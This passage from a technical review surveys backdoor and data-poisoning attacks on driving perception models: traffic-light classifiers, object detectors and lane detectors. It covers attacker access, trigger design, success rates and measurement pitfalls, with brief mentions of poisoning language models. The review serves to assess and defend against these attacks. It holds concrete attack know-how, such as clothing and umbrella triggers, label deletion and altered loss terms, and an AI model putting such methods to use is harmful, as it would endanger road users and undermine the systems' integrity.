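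| Annotator | Labels | Pixels, training code |
| Supplier of driving logs | Pixels, recorded actions, whole sequences | Labels that others add later, training code |
| Supplier of simulated objects | The simulated scene | Labels that the simulator computes |
| Supplier of a pretrained model | All the data and code of the original training | The customer's later fine-tuning |
| Contractor who trains the model | Data, labels, loss function and code | The customer's own tests |

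Only the last two positions give access to the training code. *BadDet+*, a study of object detectors, assumes this access because poisoning the data alone was unreliable against detectors in its experiments. A dataset owner therefore can't use its results to judge what an annotator or a contributor of images could do.

Goldblum and colleagues also describe an attacker in federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send updates to a central server. A participant controls everything on their own device, including the labels and the update, but has only a small share of the total data. If a vehicle fleet were trained this way, anyone who took over a single car would have the same control.

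### Changing the scene but not the label

Suppose someone puts a yellow sticker on a stop sign just before a survey car drives past. The camera records the sticker, and weeks later an annotator looks at the picture, sees a stop sign and labels it "stop". The annotator judges what the object is, and a sticker doesn't alter that. Staging a scene therefore yields clean-label poisoning, and often not even that, because correctly labelled signs with stickers teach the model to ignore stickers. An attacker who wanted the label "speed limit" would still need help from someone further along the chain. (Recorded driving actions are the exception, since the driver may really brake.)

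*Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that exploits correct labels, tested in a driving simulator. The model classified traffic lights as red, yellow or green. It was trained in one simulated town and was only 65.5 percent accurate in a second town until it was retrained there. The attacker had no access to the recordings or labels but controlled electronic billboards beside some of the second town's 37 lights. While the retraining data was being collected, a billboard showed a dog when its light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. The labels always gave the true colour. After training, the attacker switched the pictures, so that a green light appeared with the cat.

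A model retrained on clean data scored 98.25 percent, even with billboards in view. The poisoned models did much worse.

| Lights with billboards during training | Accuracy, billboards at the same lights | Accuracy, billboards at different lights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% |
| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% |
| 37 of 37 | 34% | not applicable |

The model had learned to use the billboards as evidence, and it did so even at junctions that had no billboards in training. Retraining only the last layers weakened the effect but did not remove it. With 18 lights poisoned, accuracy at those lights was 74 percent when only the last layers were retrained and 62 percent when the whole model was retrained.

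Correct labels did not hinder this attack, although they hindered the simplest sunglasses attack on faces. One likely reason is that the traffic-light model was still learning an unfamiliar town and could use the billboards as a shortcut. Another is that each billboard picture was paired with one traffic-light colour, so whenever a picture appeared, it predicted the label perfectly.

The experiment doesn't fully demonstrate a backdoor. Patel and colleagues measured how often the model was wrong, not how often it gave the answer the attacker had chosen. They also don't report how accurate the poisoned models were with no billboard in view, so it is unclear whether an ordinary test would have revealed the poisoning. On a real road, the attacker would also have to synchronize the billboards with the traffic lights, both while the company was collecting data and during the attack.

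### How realistic the assumed access is

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions in published attacks with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these people, 71.6 percent said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6 percent said that the data were public. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers compared, the attacks altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and in the other 12 they altered less than 10 percent. Most of these papers thus assumed an attacker with far more access to training data than the survey suggests is common.

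Training data that are closed to outsiders can still come from public sources. Among respondents with closed training data, 47.1 percent used no public data, but 10 percent took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Reusing models is more common: 48.1 percent of all respondents fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3 percent said they used no third-party models. For many companies, an attacker is more likely to succeed through a poisoned checkpoint than through a poisoned dataset.

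An attacker could alter at most the public share of the training data, and realistically less, because nobody controls all of it. Combining the survey with the prices of expired domains gives a more realistic figure. If a company took half its images from a collection like LAION-400M, an attacker with $1,000 could alter about 0.025 percent of its training set. That share is within the range that worked for rotated stop signs, but it is only a sixth of the share used in the universal attack on ImageNet and a two-hundredth of the share used in the laser attack.

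The survey provides little evidence about driving, because only 9.2 percent of the companies (about 25 respondents) were car makers or their suppliers, and the researchers recruited people through social media, online communities and their own contacts. Cao and colleagues, who study attacks, reach a compatible view and name the need to control training data as a limit on basic backdoor attacks against driving systems. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) reports no known poisoning incident involving autonomous vehicles. This is mildly reassuring at best, since a successful backdoor would be hard to notice.

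Newer work on other kinds of model is divided on how easily attackers can reach the training data. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that developers of language models control their training data closely, and that most published attacks simply assume access to it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, tells organisations to accept that any large dataset may contain adversarial content. For driving, the first view fits a company's own fleet logs, while the second fits data from the web, including the data used to train the general-purpose vision and language models that some driving systems now build on.

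### When a count tells more than a share

Published poisoning rates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from differences in dataset size.

| Experiment | Altered examples | Training set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal attack on ImageNet (Schneider and colleagues) | 2,000 images | About 1.28 million images | 0.16% |
| Attack on a driving world model (*BadDreamer*) | About 1,400 video windows | 28,130 windows | 5% |
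| Attack on a traffic-sign detector (*BadDet+*) | About 1,250 images | About 2,500 images | 50% |

The last row is an estimate based on *BadDet+*, which states that 50 images are about 2 percent of its traffic-sign training data. Poisoning half of that dataset means altering fewer images than poisoning 0.16 percent of ImageNet. Although the shares differ by a factor of more than 300, the image counts differ by a factor of less than two.

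The number of poisoned examples measures an attacker's effort better than their share of the training data does. An attacker buys domains, uploads photographs or puts up billboards one at a time, however much clean data the victim has. The number may also predict success better when the trigger hardly ever occurs in the clean data, because extra clean images then train the model further on the ordinary task but add almost no examples that contradict the backdoor. This may be why, in experiments on language models, a nearly constant number of poisoned documents has been enough to backdoor models of very different sizes.

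The ultraviolet-ink attack fits this explanation. Altering 1 percent of the training data was enough with German signs but not with Belgian ones. Ertler and colleagues put the German collection at about 39,000 signs and the Belgian one at about 8,900, so 1 percent is roughly 390 German examples but at most 90 Belgian ones.

A share is more useful when some clean examples also contain the trigger, as they do when the trigger is a 15-degree tilt. The attack then depends on the share of tilted signs that are mislabeled, so adding correctly labeled tilted signs weakens it. A share is also the natural way to measure how much data an insider can alter, since an annotator who labels a fifth of the data will still label about a fifth if the dataset doubles.

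The unit used to measure poisoning also varies between experiments. In *BadDet+*, the poisoning rate is the share of images in which one object carries the trigger. For one of the earlier attacks it compares, the unit is the poisoned object, and an image may contain several. For another, the rate is the probability of pasting a triggered object into each empty cell of a grid. In *BadDreamer*, the unit is a window of eight video frames, and the attacker edits a delivery rider into the first four. The 1,400 windows therefore require about 5,600 edited frames, in which the rider has to move and grow consistently. Patel and colleagues' smallest attack needed only three billboards, but each light appeared in about 1,000 training images on average, so three billboards would have altered about 3,000 images.

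The number of passes through the data also matters. Schneider and colleagues trained on ImageNet for up to 90 passes, so the model may have processed each poisoned image 90 times. Li, Huang and colleagues made about one pass through their 50 million segments, using four of the 100 frames in each. An object that a car passes in a second or two might not appear in any of those four frames.

How much data an attacker must alter depends on which of the model's three training stages they poison. Five percent of the first stage would be 2.5 million segments, or nearly 7,000 hours of driving, which nobody could stage at the roadside. Five percent of the 600,000 human-labelled segments in the second stage would be 30,000. The last stage fine-tunes the model on the 798 training scenes of the Waymo Open Dataset, and 5 percent of that is about 40 scenes of 20 seconds each. Nobody has shown that 40 scenes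 would be enough to plant a backdoor in this model, but the smallest dataset in a training pipeline is the easiest to poison and deserves the closest check.

The next table gives the most direct change an attacker would have to make in each domain. The people in the third column have the access needed to make that change, but the backdoor could still fail.

| Domain | What must change | Who could change it | Must labels be touched? |
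|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | The image and its class | Data supplier; buyer of an expired domain, for captioned web images | Usually; attacks with correct labels tend to need more poison or more knowledge of the model |
| Object detection | Part of the image, and the box or class of an object | Data supplier, or an annotator working with someone who controls the images | Usually, though some attacks alter only the image |
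| Lane detection | The road image and the points that mark each line | The same people | In the direct version |
| LiDAR detection | The 3D points and the 3D box | Fleet operator or log supplier; a bystander can add a real object but not a false box | In the direct version |
| Motion prediction and planning | Recorded paths or actions, with matching sensor data | Log supplier, or a road user who acts out the behaviour | The recording is the label, so a staged one can be true |
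| Driving world models | The earlier frames of a video window | Supplier of driving logs | No, the later frames can stay as recorded |
| Driving and robot models that take instructions | Images or instructions, and the actions that go with them | Supplier of demonstrations or of a pretrained model | Usually, because the action is the label |
| Language models | Documents, or pairs of requests and answers | Anyone whose text a developer collects; supplier of fine-tuning data | Documents have none; in fine-tuning, the answer serves as the label |

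## Testing classification triggers on object detectors

In experiments, triggers from image classification have carried over only partly to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and name it. A detector is the part of a driving system that most resembles an image classifier, because it also takes a photograph as input and assigns classes from a fixed list. If triggers carry over to any other task, they should carry over to this one. The outcome depends on what the attacker wants the detector to do, how the detector learns, and what the researchers count as a success.

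### Many answers for one object

A classifier gives each image one label, so a wrong label has to replace the right one. A detector computes many candidate boxes, often several on the same object, and gives each a confidence score. Many detectors then use non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes less confident boxes that overlap it. This step often runs separately for each class, so a "stop" box and a "speed limit" box on the same sign can both remain.

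To decide whether a box has found an object, researchers compare it with the box that an annotator drew. They divide the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover, a ratio called intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

The ratio is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch. The experiments below generally require at least 0.5.

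The size of a trigger also varies much more than in cropped pictures. *BadDet+* scaled its edited trigger to a tenth of the object's shorter side and left out any trigger smaller than 4 pixels. Signs less than 40 pixels across therefore never carried a trigger, which excludes many of the distant signs that a car has to recognize.

### What the attacker changes in the annotations

For a detector, the change depends on the attacker's goal.

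| Goal | Direct change to the annotations |
|---|---|
| Misclassify one object | Keep its box and change the class |
| Misclassify everything in view | Change the class of every box |
| Make an object disappear | Delete its box |
| Invent an object | Add a box where there is nothing |
| Report an object in the wrong place | Add a shifted box with the true class |

BadDet (Chan et al., 2022) is the usual starting point and covers every goal in the table except the last. For misclassification, the attacker adds a patch to an object in the image and changes the class of that object's box. UBA (Luo et al.) extends disappearance from one chosen class to any object. It sets the height and width of boxes to zero instead of deleting them.

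Align, by Cheng and colleagues, leaves every annotation correct. The attacker adds triggers to the background, which has no bounding boxes, so the model learns that the trigger means "no object here". When the trigger later appears on a real object, the model may treat that object as background.

Inventing objects seems to be the easiest goal. *BadDet+* did not try to improve on the existing methods because they already work well. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) uses the same kind of poisoning on a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The attacker adds false boxes to the triggered examples and keeps all the true boxes, aiming to flood the detector with candidates, which can slow and mislead it. Other attacks make a detector treat everything in view as background.

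Someone checking the annotations would probably find a deleted box the least suspicious of these changes, because one missing box in a crowded street looks like an oversight, while a person labelled as a stop sign is an obvious mistake.

### Road and drone videos

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested transfer most directly in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They put real trigger objects on traffic signs and vehicles, filmed them from moving cars and flying drones, and ran several detector designs on the videos. They concluded that the usual digital poisoning, which edits triggers into the training images, works on classifiers but does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world. Wenger and colleagues, by contrast, had found that edited triggers were good substitutes for real ones on faces.

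Doan and colleagues then built an alternative called Morphing. According to *BadDet+*, it inserts extra objects into empty parts of the training scenes and uses a curated set of photographs of physical triggers. This gives the model more varied examples than a single patch in a fixed place, but the attacker has to maintain the set of photographs, and the scenes need enough empty space.

Doan and colleagues describe Morphing as remarkably successful, even with correct labels. In their published videos, a trigger makes the detector report real give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. Other videos show stop, give-way and T-junction signs that the detector no longer reports. The videos show that these errors can happen, but how often they happen matters more for judging the risk.

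### When the right answer survives the attack

*BadDet+* trained four detectors on the Mapillary traffic-sign data with an edited blue square as the trigger. It then tested them on the same collection of real signs, Doan and colleagues' pictures of signs with physical triggers. It measured the attack success rate over triggered objects and also the true detection rate, which earlier studies lacked. The true detection rate is the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports as their correct class.

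On real signs with the trigger, the older BadDet attack made Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, report the attacker's class 94.06 percent of the time (the attack success rate). The detector still reported the true class 99.01 percent of the time (the true detection rate), so at least 93 percent of the signs received both labels and at most 1 percent received only the false one. The success rate would be near-complete by the standard of most image-classification studies, but here the attack almost always added a false label without removing the true one.

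The other detectors behaved differently. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the true detection rate, in percent, averaged over three fixed trigger positions. The last column shows results for the attack proposed in *BadDet+*, which also changes the training loss.

| Detector | BadDet | Morphing | Attack with altered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1 / 99.0 | 75.7 / 84.0 | 89.8 / 26.8 |
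| FCOS | 79.8 / 81.2 | 76.7 / 82.7 | 85.2 / 44.4 |
| DINO | 79.8 / 22.2 | 42.1 / 34.3 | 81.5 / 18.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1 / 21.8 | 73.7 / 30.1 | 67.7 / 30.9 |

Subtracting the true detection rate from the success rate gives the minimum share of signs that had only the false label. For BadDet, this is about 58 percent with DINO and 60 percent with YOLOv5. An attacker who changes only the training data can therefore replace the correct label on real signs with some detectors. However, the success rate was highest for the detector on which the attack replaced almost no correct labels.

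If a detector outputs both the true label and the false one for a sign, how much the true label protects the car depends on the software that receives the boxes. Software that uses the most confident box on each sign could still choose the false label. Neither study measured what a vehicle would do with both labels.

*BadDet+* attributes the difference to how each detector matches predictions to objects in training. DINO and YOLOv5 assign each object to a single prediction, so a false label on that object directly suppresses the true class. Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several overlapping predictions to the same object, so suppressing one has less effect because others can still predict the true class. The loss function also matters, because YOLOv5's penalises even modest confidence in the original class, while the one used by DINO and FCOS gives less weight to predictions that are already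 nearly right.

FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced duplicate labels even when *BadDet+* poisoned every eligible image. In tests with edited triggers in random positions, BadDet became effective against DINO and YOLOv5 only when more than half the images were poisoned.

### Making a sign disappear

How often triggers make objects disappear depends even more on the detector. *BadDet+* tested a simplified version of UBA that deletes the boxes of triggered objects. With this method, triggers made 0.53 percent of real signs disappear with Faster R-CNN and 70.28 percent with DINO.

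| Detector | Deleted boxes, edited trigger | Deleted boxes, real trigger | Morphing, real trigger | Altered loss, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 62.0% |
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 59.6% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% | 54.9% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% | 50.7% | 65.6% |

Switching from edited to real triggers also weakened the disappearance attack more than the misclassification attack. With FCOS, the disappearance rate fell from 59 to 15 percent, while BadDet's misclassification rate fell only from 93 to 80 percent. Some of the drop may come from the change of dataset, since the real signs are a separate collection. But that change affected both attacks, so it does not easily explain why the disappearance rate fell more.

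The training process suggests why making a detector miss an object is harder than making it misclassify one. In training, an object without a box counts as background, and nearly all of the detector's predictions in any image are background already. The few predictions that fall on the triggered object therefore have little influence on the total loss. A false class gives a much stronger signal because it comes with a box that the detector is trained to predict.

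### Three measures that can disagree

The weakness of these attacks was easy to miss because researchers often used mean average precision, the standard score for detectors, to judge whether objects had disappeared. To compute it, they rank the boxes of each class by confidence and combine precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. They then average the result over all classes. A low score on triggered images can mean that the detector missed the objects, or that it found them but added many false boxes.

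The difference can be large with UBA. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, a poisoned FCOS detector scored 37.6 on ordinary images. When every object carried a trigger, it scored 4.9, although only 28.7 percent of the objects had disappeared. *BadDet+* found duplicate and phantom boxes near the remaining objects, and attributes them to the zero-sized boxes that UBA puts in the training data. With DINO, the score fell to 0.2 and 97.9 percent of the objects disappeared.

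Average precision is still useful for checking whether poisoning harms a detector on clean images. BadDet reduced Faster R-CNN's score on the Mapillary signs from 55.3 to 48.7, a large enough drop for a developer with a clean comparison model to investigate. DINO's score fell only from 59.3 to 58.1.

Even success rates are not always comparable. *BadDet+* tests one triggered object at a time and records the result for that object. For targeted misclassification, the formula in *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) counts a whole image as a success if at least one box on a real object has the attacker's class. If a street scene contains ten cars and the detector misclassifies one, this formula gives 100 percent, while a count over objects would give 10 percent.

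### An attack that changes the loss

The attack proposed in *BadDet+* is much stronger than deleting boxes, but it needs an attacker who controls training, so a corrupted dataset alone cannot produce it. It adds a penalty to the detector's ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}-\log\left[1-\sigma\left(z_{j,y_i}-\tau\right)\right]$$

The sum covers every pair of a triggered object i and a predicted box j that overlaps it enough. The term z is the raw score that box j gives to the object's true class y_i, τ is a threshold, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is large when the true-class score is well above the threshold, so training pushes the score down, and it is close to zero when the score is well below the threshold.

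The same formula works for both goals because the penalty only suppresses the correct prediction, and the ordinary loss then trains the detector to predict whatever the poisoned annotations contain. That is the false class for misclassification and background for disappearance.

On edited COCO images, BadDet+ reduced the true detection rate to 3.2 percent or less with every detector tested, compared with 45 to 76 percent for BadDet. It was less effective on real signs, where the detectors still reported between 19 and 44 percent correctly. With YOLOv5, the penalty made the attack less effective than plain BadDet. *BadDet+* suggests that YOLOv5's loss already strongly pushes predictions away from the true class, so the penalty duplicates that effect.

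Fine-tuning the detectors on a small clean dataset often failed to remove the backdoor.

### Where the two studies disagree

Doan and colleagues concluded that digital poisoning fails on detectors in the real world and that Morphing works. But *BadDet+* used their real signs and found that BadDet, a digital poisoning method, caused a higher misclassification rate than Morphing on all four detectors. The gap was nearly 38 percentage points with DINO.

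Counting true labels resolves part of the conflict. BadDet almost never replaced the correct label on Faster R-CNN, which fits Doan and colleagues' conclusion, but it often did so on DINO and YOLOv5, which does not fit. At making objects disappear, Morphing did better than deleting boxes on three of the four detectors, though by less than one point on FCOS, and worse on DINO.

Differences in set-up may explain the remaining conflict. *BadDet+* grouped the signs into broad classes and left out images containing signs of the "other" class, whereas Doan and colleagues' videos show attacks that change one speed-limit class to another. *BadDet+* also adapted Morphing's disappearance attack to work on any class, and a method can become weaker when another team adapts it to a different task. No experiment has separated these explanations, so an evaluator should look for a result on the detector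 design in question rather than rely on either general verdict.

*BadDet+* also concludes too strongly that data poisoning alone is not enough to make objects disappear. Its own table shows a 70 percent disappearance rate on real signs with the DINO detector when the only poisoning was deleting bounding boxes from the training labels. Experiments with clothing have produced higher rates on other detectors.

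### A trigger in the wrong place or at the wrong size

In many classification experiments, the trigger sits in the same corner of every image. Liu and colleagues tested how far from that corner a trigger still works on an object detector. They added a small patch to the top left of each poisoned training image, relabelled every object in those images as a person, and trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, on the data. They then slid the patch across the test images and measured the attack's success rate at 144 positions.

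When the patch was in one place during training, the attack worked much better near that position, but its average success rate across the image was only about 4 percent, for patches 10 to 40 pixels wide in images 640 pixels wide. Training with the patch in two places raised the average to between 17 and 47 percent, depending on the places, but success still fell with distance from both. In a later test on COCO, a corner patch succeeded 85 percent of the time in the corner used in training but only 4 percent on average across the image, so testing only that corner would have made the backdoor look strong.

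The trigger's size also affected how often it worked. A detector trained with a 50-pixel patch responded to it 87 percent of the time at that size, about 70 percent when the patch was twice as wide, and less than 10 percent when it was a fifth as wide. The apparent size of a trigger on a road sign changes this much as a car approaches.

Align has the same weakness. Its original version uses a trigger of one fixed size, and on COCO its success rate with Faster R-CNN fell from 62 to 38 percent when *BadDet+* scaled the trigger to each object. Varying the size in training removed the drop. With DINO, the varied version made 80 percent of objects disappear, with every annotation correct, but the detector's score on clean images fell from 50.4 to 38.5, a loss that would be hard to hide.

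Position is less of a problem when the trigger is attached to an object. When *BadDet+* used random positions within the box instead of fixed ones, BadDet's success rate on edited signs fell from 93 to 85 percent with FCOS and from 96 to 94 percent with Faster R-CNN. The corner patch is a harder test because the detector has to link it to objects elsewhere in the scene.

### Clothing

One response is to use a real object and photograph it in many conditions. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it, bought for about $3.50. The researchers filmed three volunteers, drew boxes around everyone except the person in the blue shirt, and added 552 of the images to a standard training set of about 14,000. People in black or yellow versions of the shirt kept their boxes,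 so that the model would learn to ignore only people in the blue one.

Ma and colleagues then filmed other people at distances of up to 10 metres, indoors and outdoors, sometimes in crowds. Poisoning the training data was enough to make YOLO-V3 miss the wearer in 98 percent of frames on average, and CenterNet in 99 percent. Both are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

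More varied poisoned pictures made the attack clearly more successful. The average success rate with YOLO-V3 was 86 percent without the last 50 pictures, which showed the shirt in poor light and at longer distances. Adding them raised the success rate from 58 to 100 percent in one outdoor video with a crowd.

Faster R-CNN resisted this attack too. The average success rate was 14 percent, and most of that came from two videos shot at the entrance of an underground car park. In the other 14 videos, it was below 12 percent. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. Ma and colleagues point out that the first stage trains on only a random sample of the background regions, so it often skips the person whose box is missing. When they controlled the training and forced the detector to treat the wearer as background, the average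 rose to 94 percent. Together with the results on traffic signs, this is good evidence that it is hard to make Faster R-CNN miss objects by altering only its training data.

The backdoor was fairly precise. When the wearer was seen from behind, with the bear hidden, the detector missed them in under 1 percent of frames. Three blue shirts with other pictures triggered the backdoor in 0.4, 14.5 and 0 percent of frames. Ma and colleagues expect that adding correctly labelled examples of other pictures to the training data would reduce these false alarms, just as adding black and yellow shirts had reduced those caused by colour.

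The backdoor also survived retraining, a common way to reuse a model. Retraining a backdoored CenterNet model to recognise elephants and stop signs as well lowered the attack's average success rate from 99 to 79 percent. At 60 frames a second, the detector would then find the wearer in about 13 frames each second, if the attack's failures are evenly spread. Whether a car would still react depends on how its software combines frames, which the experiment did not cover.

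### Objects seen from many angles

Another response is to edit the training images so that the detector learns how the trigger can look. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) scales the trigger to the size of each object, to imitate distance, and trains the detector on deliberately difficult distortions of the trigger. Ma and colleagues note that this requires control of the training process.

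Liu and colleagues used a mug as the trigger. They photographed it from many directions and edited the pictures into training images at random positions and sizes. With a 50-pixel trigger, their misclassification attack succeeded 83 percent of the time on average across the image, compared with 4 percent for the corner patch. Averaged over six attack goals, the success rates were 91 percent for the mug and 21 percent for the corner patch.

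The attacks altered a large share of the training images, 30 percent for misclassification and 70 percent for disappearance. Liu and colleagues also assume an attacker who controls the whole training process and redraws the mug's angle, place and size as training proceeds. Because the attack uses the detector's ordinary loss, someone who could only supply data might achieve something similar with a large enough fixed set of varied images, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. The experiment shows that a detector can learn to respond to a trigger anywhere in the picture, but the trigger was edited into the images, and the method remains untested with a real mug in front of a camera.

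### Relations between objects

A trigger can also be an arrangement of ordinary objects, which a classifier that sees one cropped object at a time could not use. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses a person under an umbrella. The trigger is present when the umbrella's bounding box extends past the person's on both sides and the top of the person's box falls between the top and bottom of the umbrella's. Dataset annotations already contain these boxes, so a simple search finds every matching pair.

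The attacker changes only the annotations. Zhao and colleagues found 1,779 matching images in COCO, 1.5 percent of the training set, and either relabelled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's box. A contractor who does the labelling could carry out this attack without help, unlike the attacks that need an edited patch.

The tests used two detectors, YOLO-V3 and YOLO-V8, and nine videos of real people with umbrellas. In six videos with varied light, angles and distances of up to 17 metres, the attacks succeeded in about 99 percent of frames on average. When the umbrella moved, the averages were 95 to 98 percent, though those videos featured only two people and two umbrellas. The results were probably steady because an arrangement of boxes changes less with the light than a colour or pattern does.

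The detector seems to have learned the arrangement of a person under an umbrella. Zhao and colleagues examined two of YOLO-V3's output layers and found the effect only in the one whose cells cover larger areas. The cells in the finer layer are probably too small to cover both the person and the umbrella. In a picture of three people, only the one under the umbrella got a high stop-sign score.

The boundary between trigger and non-trigger was less exact in practice than in the definition. On average, 0.5 to 3.9 percent of frames without a valid arrangement set off the backdoor, and in one video 11 percent did. Most failures and false alarms occurred when the umbrella was near the limit of the defined positions.

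The attack also needs an arrangement that is common enough in the data. Zhao and colleagues found that success levelled off only when at least 0.9 percent of the images were poisoned. If five annotators split COCO equally, the images with this arrangement that each one handled would make up about 0.3 percent of the dataset, and the other four would label theirs correctly. A single annotator would therefore probably fail, although the whole labelling contractor could succeed.

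A common trigger also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because people carrying umbrellas in the rain can activate the backdoor by accident. The backdoor reduced average precision on COCO's clean validation images by less than one point, so the overall score would not reveal it. An evaluator would probably find it by checking the results for people with umbrellas separately.

Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom*, use the overlap of two objects, such as a car and a pedestrian, to exploit non-maximum suppression. They train the detector to be more confident about the trigger object than about the victim, so that the victim's box is suppressed when the two overlap. For misclassification, the attacker also adds an overlapping box with the false class. An additional loss term enforces the order of confidence, so the attacker must control training.

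*Phantom* reports success rates of 78.5 to 89.2 percent on COCO across four recent YOLO versions, and 90.7 to 98 percent on PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 classes. In photographs of outdoor tests, the detector labels a pedestrian beside a car as a pizza or misses the pedestrian entirely. The attack is very sensitive to the size and position of the trigger object, and it does not work on DETR, which has no suppression step to exploit. This dependence on architecture follows directly from the attack's mechanism, whereas for the T-shirt it had to be found by experiment.

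| Trigger | What the attacker needs | Where it worked | Where it failed or was not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue T-shirt (Ma and colleagues) | Add pictures with boxes missing, about 3% of the data | YOLO-V3, YOLO-V4 and CenterNet, on real video | Faster R-CNN, unless the attacker controls training |
| Mug from many angles (Liu and colleagues) | Control training and alter 30 to 70% of the images | DETR, on edited images | No test with a real mug |
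| Person under an umbrella (Zhao and colleagues) | Change labels on 1.5% of the images | YOLO-V3 and YOLO-V8, on real video | No test on Faster R-CNN or DETR |
| Overlapping objects (Huo and colleagues) | Control training and change labels | Four YOLO versions | DETR |

For a dataset owner, the T-shirt and the umbrella are the more serious cases because neither attack requires access to training. Both were tested mainly on everyday scenes with people fairly close to a fixed or hand-held camera. The tests from moving cars used patches on signs and vehicles, and their results were much less consistent.

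## Lane detection, LiDAR and thermal cameras

Lane detectors work on photographs, like image classifiers and ordinary object detectors, but they output lines, so their annotations contain no class for an attacker to swap. LiDAR and thermal detectors output boxes and classes, but a coloured sticker may barely show up in their input. Considering lane detectors separately from LiDAR and thermal detectors makes it easier to tell which parts of a backdoor attack depend on the output and which depend on the sensor.

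### Lanes as lists of points

Lane detection algorithms use the annotated points along each lane boundary in different ways. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds. SCNN classifies each pixel as part of a boundary or not. UltraFast picks the most likely position of each boundary in each row of the image. PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve, and LaneATT adjusts candidate lines, much as an object detector adjusts candidate boxes. The researchers assumed an attacker at a data vendor or annotation company who doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use, so the same altered data had to work on all four.

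Their trigger is a pair of traffic cones placed close together in the next lane, one upright and one lying on its side. Cones look normal on a road, but the researchers found no such arrangement in common driving datasets. They edited the cones into training images and redrew a lane boundary so it ran in the wrong direction.

Without classes, an ordinary attack success rate makes little sense. Counting misplaced points doesn't help much, because two results with the same count can send a car to very different places. Han and colleagues instead measured the angle between the true and the predicted direction of travel:

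$$\alpha=\arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert\,\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}$$

P_s is the vehicle's position, P_g is the midpoint between the far ends of the two true lane boundaries, and P_t is the corresponding midpoint for the predicted boundaries. All three are points in the camera image, so α is not the angle by which a car would turn.

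The training data was TuSimple, a highway dataset with 3,626 training images. The table gives the average angle on 50 test images that contained the cones.

| Lane detector | No poisoning | 20 poisoned images (0.6%) | 100 poisoned images (2.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

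The cones barely affected the unpoisoned models, so the poisoning caused the errors. Twenty poisoned images were enough to cause most of the error, as expected for a trigger that never occurs in the clean data. On images without cones, the poisoned models' average error stayed below 3 degrees. The paper's introduction also mentions a success rate of about 96 percent, but its results tables contain only angles.

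#### Annotations that match the picture

In a second version of the attack, every annotation matches the full-size picture an annotator would see. Training software usually shrinks images to a fixed size, and common shrinking methods give some pixels far more weight than others. An attacker can alter the heavily weighted pixels so that the full-size picture shows an ordinary right-hand bend while the shrunken one shows a left-hand bend with two cones. The model therefore learns from a picture of a left-hand bend with an annotation for a right-hand bend.

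This attack requires access to the images instead of the annotations. Someone who supplies images for others to annotate could carry it out if they can guess the method used to shrink the images. That isn't hard, since most of the 21 open-source lane detectors the researchers checked used one of two methods. The average error on images with cones was 21 to 35 degrees. A dataset owner could look for the altered images by inspecting the dataset after resizing, but few annotation companies would do this.

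Han and colleagues also tested the attacks with real cones, using a Baidu Apollo car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. In one run, the small vehicle's lane detector mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit the trees beside the road. Few backdoor experiments test how a vehicle actually moves. But the road results are pictures and videos of individual runs, so they don't show how often the attack would work.

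### Mud, cones and the choice of position

In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a patch of mud or a traffic cone to road scenes. Their method, DBALD, assumes a better-informed attacker, who has the training data and knows which lane detector the victim will use. The attacker edits the annotations by shifting every lane sideways by 60 pixels, rotating the lanes by 9 degrees, or deleting them.

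The attacker uses a detector with the same design as the victim's to calculate how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, then places the trigger on the patch of road with the strongest response. With 10 percent of the training images poisoned, success rates across four detectors and the different edits ranged from 65 to 82 percent on CULane, a dataset of busy city streets, and from 72 to 97 percent on TuSimple.

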